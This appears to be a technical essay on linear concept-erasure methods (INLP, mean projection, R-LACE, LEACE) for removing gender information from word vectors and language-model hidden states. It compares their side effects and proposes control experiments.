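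It is also unclear what a text with gender "absent" would look like. Changing "she" to "he" gives a definite sentence to compare with the original, but removing gender does not. You et al. count a sentence as neutral if it uses forms such as "they" or "fisher", so "They were nurturing" would qualify. It might not qualify under the stricter standard of Alexander et al., who look for any wording that helps predict gender.

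INLP aims to remove any gender difference that a linear classifier can detect. A defender of the method can reply that one can check this without deciding how a genderless person would be described, but very different texts can meet the standard. Alexander and colleagues' edited letters refer to every applicant as "she", so the pronouns no longer distinguish women from men, yet the letters are full of gendered words. A model could treat men and women equally by using "nurturing" for both as often as it once did for women, as often as it once did for men, or never.

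## How many directions need to be removed

If "nurturing" and "assertive" are each associated more with one gender, any method that removes gender will affect them. The trait words may also be missing because INLP deletes more directions than necessary to remove gender, and the extra directions carry other meaning. Both explanations may be true, but if deleting the extra directions causes most of the loss, a method that deletes fewer should avoid most of it.

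Mean projection, R-LACE (also written RLACE) and LEACE can each remove the linear signal of a two-class property by deleting a single direction, but they differ in how they find that direction.

### Making the class means equal

Haghighatkhah and colleagues introduced mean projection, the simplest of the three. One averages the women's vectors, averages the men's vectors, and deletes the direction that joins the two averages. With $\mu_f$ and $\mu_m$ as the class means,

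$$w = \frac{\mu_f - \mu_m}{\lVert \mu_f - \mu_m \rVert}, \qquad x' = x - (x \cdot w)\,w.$$

The two means differed only along $w$, so they are equal after the deletion. *LEACE* shows that when the means are equal, the vectors are linearly guarded in the loss-based sense.

If the mean representations of women and men are equal, any linear classifier gives both groups the same average score. Spreading the scores within a group around that average only adds to a convex loss. For example, suppose the target for women is 1 and the loss is the squared distance from the target. Two women with scores of 3 and −1 have an average loss of 4, but if both had their average score of 1, the loss would be zero. The classifier therefore does best by giving everyone the same score, which means it can't distinguish women from men.

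The argument doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so one direction is enough for two classes even in a large model. A word's logit is a linear function of the hidden state, so once the means are equal, "nurturing" has the same average logit across the female and male contexts used to compute the edit. Its average probability can still differ between the two groups, because the softmax is not linear.

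Mean projection can fail when a few extreme vectors pull a class mean away from where most of the class lies. The projection then leaves most of the two classes separated. Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe a version with stronger guarantees that uses a kind of multidimensional median, but computing it takes too long for vectors of 300 numbers.

### The LEACE formula

LEACE also makes the means equal, but with the smallest possible average change to the vectors. Its formula is

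$$x' = x - W^{-1}\,\Pi\,W\,(x - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix $W$ rescales them so that every dimension has the same spread and no two dimensions are correlated. $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the rescaled vector that varies with the label, and $W^{-1}$ undoes the rescaling. (If some dimensions never vary, a pseudoinverse takes the place of $W^{-1}$.)

For two classes, the formula reduces to something easier to read. With $d = \mu_f - \mu_m$ and $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the vectors,

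$$x' = x - \frac{d^T\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{d^T\Sigma^{-1}d}\;d.$$

The fraction in the LEACE formula estimates how much gender signal the vector contains, and the formula subtracts that amount along $d$, the line between the means. The estimate uses the direction that best predicts gender, $\Sigma^{-1}d$, which is the direction of the least-squares classifier. INLP both measures and subtracts along the classifier's direction, which is why it usually has to repeat these steps.

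In the earlier example with the vectors $(S + N,\; N)$, the classifier's direction is $(1, -1)$ and the means differ along $(1, 0)$. The formula subtracts $(S + N) - N = S$ from the first coordinate, leaving $(N, N)$.

### Searching for the best direction

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues treat erasure as a game between two players. One chooses the weights $\theta$ of a linear classifier so as to make its loss small. The other chooses a projection $P$ that deletes $k$ directions, so as to make the loss large:

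$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_{n} \ell\big(y_n,\; \theta^T P x_n\big)$$

The sum is over the training vectors $x_n$ with labels $y_n$, and $\ell$ is the loss. INLP finds the best classifier and deletes its direction, regardless of how well the next classifier will do. The goal of the game is to find the deletion after which even the best remaining classifier has a high loss.

For classification, they found no exact formula for the solution, and searching among projections is difficult because the average of two projections is generally not a projection. R-LACE therefore widens the search to matrices that can partially delete directions, such as half of one and half of another. It alternates between a small step that improves the classifier and a small step that changes the matrix to make the classifier perform worse. After each change to the matrix, it moves to the nearest allowed matrix.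 In the gender experiments, the final matrix was close to a true projection.

### One direction for gender in word vectors

On the GloVe vectors from the original INLP experiment, R-LACE deleted one direction and brought a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender down to almost 50%, which is chance. INLP had not reached chance after deleting 20 directions. Deleting between one and ten directions with the older method of Bolukbasi and colleagues made no significant difference, so whether deleting one direction is enough depends on which direction it is.

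Mean projection gave much the same result. With two classes, removing one direction lowered accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach that level. With neutral words as a third class, mean projection had to remove two directions to lower accuracy to about 34%, close to the chance level of one in three, and INLP needed 12 rounds. The number of rounds INLP needs differs between the two papers but is more than ten in both.

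The original INLP paper concluded that gender occupies many directions because many orthogonal classifiers could each predict it. The later results contradict that conclusion, but not the observation behind it. A classifier can predict gender along any direction in which the class means differ at all, and a 300-dimensional space has a great many such directions. Once the means are equal, none of these classifiers can predict gender.

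INLP's extra deletions had side effects. Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the check on the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words and found that mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, compared with 43 for INLP. For 22 first names, mean projection changed 24 of the 66 neighbours, compared with 56 for INLP. More than half of the 24 replacements were other first names, whereas most of INLP's replacements were not ordinary names. The names had seemed the best guide to how INLP might treat "nurturing", and most of the damage to them was avoidable.

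Haghighatkhah and colleagues also explained why agreement with human similarity ratings on SimLex-999 had risen after INLP in the 2020 experiment. Most of the rise came between the 8th and 14th rounds, when accuracy at predicting gender was already approaching chance. So they replaced the later rounds with random deletions, drawn mostly from the directions in which the vectors vary most, and repeated this 500 times.

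| Deletions | SimLex-999 correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.373 |
| Mean projection | 0.385 |
| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 |
| Mean projection, then 34 random directions | 0.478 on average |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random directions | 0.486 on average |
| 35 random directions | 0.447 on average |

Deleting random directions reproduced nearly all of the improvement, so the improvement had little to do with gender. The later rounds of INLP behaved like random deletions. These extra deletions happened to help here, but in a language model they could remove information the model uses to predict the next word.

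### Biographies and newer models

The harm from removing more directions than necessary is clearer for biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues compared R-LACE with INLP on BERT hidden states, after reducing them to 300 dimensions. They retrained the profession classifier after each edit. Always guessing the more common gender would have been correct 53.5% of the time.

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap between men and women |
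|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

INLP lost seven points of profession accuracy, while R-LACE lost only a fraction of a point for the same result. The number of directions is only part of the reason, since R-LACE lost less than two points even when it deleted 100. INLP's hundred directions must have held more information about professions than R-LACE's hundred did. This fits Kumar and colleagues' prediction that the classifiers pick up whatever correlates with gender. On four datasets, they found that INLP removed more task information as the correlation between the task and the property being removed grew, until the task classifier did no better than chance.

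In the table, INLP's gap of 0.099 is slightly smaller than the 0.109 left by removing a single R-LACE direction, and R-LACE's own gap shrank a little with 100 directions. Some of the extra directions may therefore hold traces of bias that a linear gender classifier doesn't need. In a version of BERT trained further on the profession task, removing the extra directions barely affected profession accuracy, which was about 85% after every edit.

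LEACE produced a similar result by removing one direction. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but also widened the gap to 0.158. A language model with fixed output vectors isn't retrained after the edit, so it can't recover the lost accuracy or relearn the bias this way.

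Two later comparisons used larger models, though neither concerned gender. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examined a signal in models' hidden states that indicates whether an answer is correct. Removing one direction found by R-LACE reduced this signal to chance in all five models tested. After 32 rounds of INLP, classifiers still had an AUC of 0.58 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) tried to erase seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour, from models including two Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Mahesh edited. They fitted each edit on 120 examples. They then trained a new classifier to detect the trait and tested it on examples that had not been used to fit the edit or train the classifier.

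| Edit | Average accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|
| None | 89.3% |
| LEACE, 1 direction | 66.3% |
| 1 random direction | 89.3% |
| INLP, 20 directions | 66.9% |
| 20 random directions | 89.1% |

Removing one LEACE direction lowered accuracy as much as removing twenty INLP directions, while removing random directions had almost no effect. But LEACE and INLP both left accuracy well above the 50% expected by chance. Equalizing the means in 120 training examples does not guarantee equal means in new ones, whichever method is used. Razdan and Balamurugan did not generate text after these edits, so their experiment does not show whether removing one direction instead of twenty would also have preserved more of the model's vocabulary.

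### What surplus deletions do to word prediction

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured how removing surplus directions affects word prediction. They removed grammatical properties rather than gender from BERT's hidden states, then checked how often the model still identified the right word. In the main version of the test, the word was visible in the input, so the unedited model was right 94.1% of the time.

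They also ran a random-projection control for each edit, deleting the same number of randomly chosen directions. Only harm beyond what the control causes can be attributed to the information encoded in the edit's directions.

| Property | Method | Directions | Accuracy after the edit | Accuracy after random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency (41 labels) | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
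| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech (45 labels) | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech (12 labels) | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Dependency labels describe a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object. INLP needed 779 projections to remove them from BERT's hidden states. Each hidden state has only 768 numbers, so the directions cannot all have been orthogonal, and they overlapped enough to leave about 110 of the original 739 independent dimensions. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7%, but removing 779 random directions lowered it even further, so the drop is not evidence that BERT relies heavily on dependency labels.

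Removing 41 directions lowered accuracy by about 15 points with mean projection and about 7 with LEACE, while removing 41 random directions had little effect. These results show much more clearly than the INLP result that the model uses this grammatical information, though far less than INLP suggested.

To separate the two kinds of loss more directly, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the edited model the correct dependency labels again. If the edit had removed only those labels, accuracy should have recovered fully. It rose to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP, which had also destroyed information that the labels could not replace.

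The pattern was the same when the model had to guess a hidden word, a task closer to text generation. Accuracy for dependency labels fell from 57.0% to 17.0% with INLP, to 44.6% with mean projection, and to 48.2% with LEACE. The figures come from single runs, but the differences between the methods are too large for that to matter much.

The experiment is good evidence that INLP can do a lot of unnecessary damage. It's weaker evidence about gender, which has two classes in these experiments instead of 41, so INLP needs to remove far fewer directions. The coarse part-of-speech labels are a better comparison. INLP deleted almost a third of the dimensions for those labels and still did more harm than the random control, so the harm depended on which directions it removed as well as how many.

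### Two dozen directions out of 4,096

Mahesh's projection removed 23 to 26 directions from 4,096-dimensional hidden states, or about 0.6% of the dimensions. Removing that many random directions would delete about 0.6% of a hidden state's squared length on average, which is usually harmless. A similar control in *LEACE*'s part-of-speech experiment on LLaMA 7B deleted as many random directions at every layer as the erasure required (17 in the BERT experiment), and the loss did not change.

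The number of directions alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large drop in trait words. But removing a few well-chosen directions can have a large effect. In the same LLaMA model, erasing the part-of-speech directions more than doubled the model's loss. In BERT, removing 12 directions chosen by mean projection lowered accuracy by seven points, while removing 12 random ones had no visible effect.

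INLP's directions all lie in the space that the training vectors span, so they are not random either. Mahesh used 39 pairs of gendered words, which presumably gave 78 vectors. (The paper mentions "averaging each pair", but averaging "king" with "queen" would cancel the gender difference, so the averaging was probably over the pieces of each word.) 26 directions are very few out of 4,096 dimensions, but they are a third of the 78 that the training words can span.

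A few directions may also account for much of a hidden state's length. In the Llama model mentioned earlier, the average hidden state, which is a single direction, makes up about a fifth of the squared length. If INLP's directions overlap with that one, or with others along which the hidden states are large, removing them could change many logits at once. Nobody has reported how much of the length Mahesh's projection removed, although measuring it would take only a few lines of code.

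### Too few words for so many dimensions

The size of the word list is another reason to suspect that more directions were removed than necessary, but this is an inference, since Mahesh reports no test of it.

A linear classifier with 4,096 adjustable weights can reproduce any labelling of the 78 words, even a random one, as long as none of their vectors is a linear combination of the others. This is because it has to satisfy only 78 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Small training sets of real hidden states are often separable too. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six datasets at 28 layers each and found a perfect linear separation of the training examples in 152 of the 168 cases. Those labels were genuine, but in so many dimensions, perfect accuracy on the training set is weak evidence that a classifier has found a real property.

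Deleting a couple of dozen directions does not change this. Each deletion removes at most one dimension from the span of the word vectors, so after 26 rounds at least 52 of the 78 projected vectors are still linearly independent. A linear classifier can therefore label all 52 correctly, which is 67% of the list. Mahesh's loop was supposed to stop when accuracy fell to 55%, five points above chance.

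So the loop cannot have stopped because every linear classifier failed on the list. Perhaps the program measured accuracy on words held out of training. Or its classifier, which had a strong penalty on large weights, may have failed where another would have succeeded. The loop also stopped if the weights shrank almost to zero.

By the loss-based definition, removing one direction would have been enough for this list. If the first classifier had used the direction between the class means, no weights could have reduced the loss in the second round, so the penalty would have pushed the weights to zero and the loop would have ended. The 23 to 26 rounds therefore result from how INLP chooses directions and don't measure how many directions gender occupies.

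The later rounds probably had less and less gender signal left to remove. Even along a direction unrelated to gender, the averages of two groups of 39 independently chosen words would typically differ by about 0.23 standard deviations. With 7,500 words per group, as in the GloVe experiment, the typical difference would be 0.016. Pairing the words reduces these accidental differences, because "king" and "queen" have much in common besides gender, but it doesn't eliminate them. Once the strong gender signals are gone, an accidental difference can be as useful to the classifier as a real one.

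If slightly more of the feminine words than the masculine words in the list happened to be associated with family life, a classifier trained in a late iteration could use that association to sort them, and INLP would delete the direction. The same direction might help the model choose between "caring" and a neutral word when it generates text. Deleting it would then make the model worse at using a communal adjective because of a chance pattern in the list, even if the adjective had no gender component.

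Most directions in a space this large have little to do with any given adjective, so an accidental direction may not affect trait words. An effect is more plausible here because the directions are built from words such as "father" and "queen", which refer to people. Such directions are more likely than random ones to carry information about people, which a model needs when it describes a worker.

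The same shortage of data would affect mean projection and LEACE, because the single direction each removes would also partly reflect chance patterns in the word list. LEACE must also estimate a covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions from 78 vectors. But estimating the covariance doesn't require gender labels, so one could use ordinary text for that and the word list only for the means.

### Control runs for the Llama experiment

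A few extra runs could distinguish between these explanations. Each would use Mahesh's prompts and sampling settings, with separate counts for agentic and communal words. Fitting the projection is quick, so generating the sentences would take most of the time.

| Run | What it would mean if trait words were as rare as after INLP |
|---|---|
| Unedited Llama 3.1 8B | The projection made little difference to their frequency. |
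| 26 random directions | Deleting that many directions of any kind is enough. |
| 26 random directions within the span of the word vectors | Deleting information about the listed words is enough, whether or not it concerns gender. |
| INLP with shuffled gender labels | Directions fitted to accidents of the list are enough. |
| Mean projection or LEACE | One direction is enough, and the surplus is not needed to explain the loss. |

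One could shuffle the labels by swapping the two genders in a randomly chosen half of the pairs. "King" might then be labeled feminine while "father" stayed masculine. This keeps the words and the pairing the same but mostly cancels the gender difference between the two groups. The shuffled run should remove the same number of directions as the real one, even if its stopping rule would end it sooner.

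*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used both kinds of control on a much smaller language model. The experimenters found a direction that indicated whether a name had already appeared in the text. Removing more and more of it lowered accuracy on a two-way choice from 31.7% to 23.0%. Removing directions fitted to shuffled labels, or five random directions, did not produce the same decline, so the effect was specific to that direction.

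Counting trait words after every round of INLP would be a finer test. If most of them disappeared in the first round or two, their overlap with gender would be the likelier cause. A loss that built up over the last fifteen rounds would suggest that removing surplus directions was the cause, especially if a projection learned from a different list of gendered words did not reduce the number of trait words.
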